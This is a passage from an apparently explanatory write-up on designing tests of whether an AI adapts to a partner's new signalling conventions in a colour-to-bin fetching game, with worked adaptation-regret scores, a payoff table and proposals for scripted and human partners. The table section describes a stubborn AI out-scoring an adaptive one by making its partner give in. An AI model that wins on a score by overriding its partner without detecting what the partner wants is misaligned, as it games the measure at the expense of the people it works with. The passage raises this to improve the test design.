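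A random pairing tests whether the AI can learn four separate meanings, but many improvised conventions are rules. In a second version, the chart could stay the same while the partner starts using each colour to mean the bin a fixed, randomly chosen number of places after the one on the chart. One example could then be enough to work out the other colours. If the AI gets a colour right the first time it appears under the new rule, it has probably learned the rule rather than a list of cases.

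### A worked score

Suppose the chart and the new pairing are equally good, so each of the first 20 rounds is worth 5 points. The partner introduces the new pairing after round 8, which leaves 12 rounds worth 60 points. If the AI misses three of them, it and its partner lose 15 of the 60 points, or 25%. This loss is adaptation regret with *T* = 12 and *C*\* = 5.

The score should count only the rounds after the change. Over all 20 rounds, this AI would score 85 out of 100, which might look like occasional carelessness. An AI that never noticed the new pairing would still score 40.

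Some of the loss is unavoidable, even for an AI that remembers each new meaning after seeing it once and assumes that no two colours share a bin. Such an AI misses round 9 because it has no warning of the change. It then has to guess among three bins for the second colour and between two for the third, after which it can work out the fourth. On average, it misses 1 + 2/3 + 1/2 rounds, or about 2.2, and loses about 11 points, only slightly fewer than the AI that lost 15.

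The score alone can also reward the wrong behaviour. The table compares the points earned in rounds 9 to 20 by an AI that learns the new pairing after three mistakes and by one that keeps to the chart.

| Value of a correct fetch under the chart | The AI learns the new pairing | The AI keeps to the chart and the partner gives in after one round | The AI keeps to the chart and the partner never gives in |
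|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points (new pairing better) | 45 | 33 | 0 |
| 5 points (equal) | 45 | 55 | 0 |
| 7 points (new pairing worse) | 45 | 77 | 0 |

When the two rules are equally good and the partner gives in easily, the stubborn AI scores 10 points more than the one that learns, but it may never have detected that its partner was trying to start a convention. The test therefore needs both fixed and adaptive partners, and perhaps some that stop adapting after a set number of moves, like those Sriraman and colleagues used. It should also record who gave in. An AI is choosing sensibly between steering and following if it brings the partner back to the chart when the chart is worth 7 points and learns the new pairing when the chart is worth 3, but not if it does the same thing in every session.

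Scripted partners suit a first round of testing because the experimenters know exactly which rule they use and when it starts. However, scripted partners can't report whether they minded giving in. In a second round, people should take the partner's place, introduce the new pairing themselves and press a button whenever the AI seems to ignore it. Afterwards, they could rate statements from the 2025 Hanabi experiment, such as "The bot understands my intentions". Other people should take the AI's place to show how many rounds a person would need to adopt the pairing.

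The AI should also be allowed to ask questions in some sessions, losing, say, 2 points for each one. An AI that misses round 9 and then asks what all four colours now mean would lose 7 points instead of 15. An AI that asks after every signal in rounds 9 to 20 would lose 24 points on questions, more than it could save.
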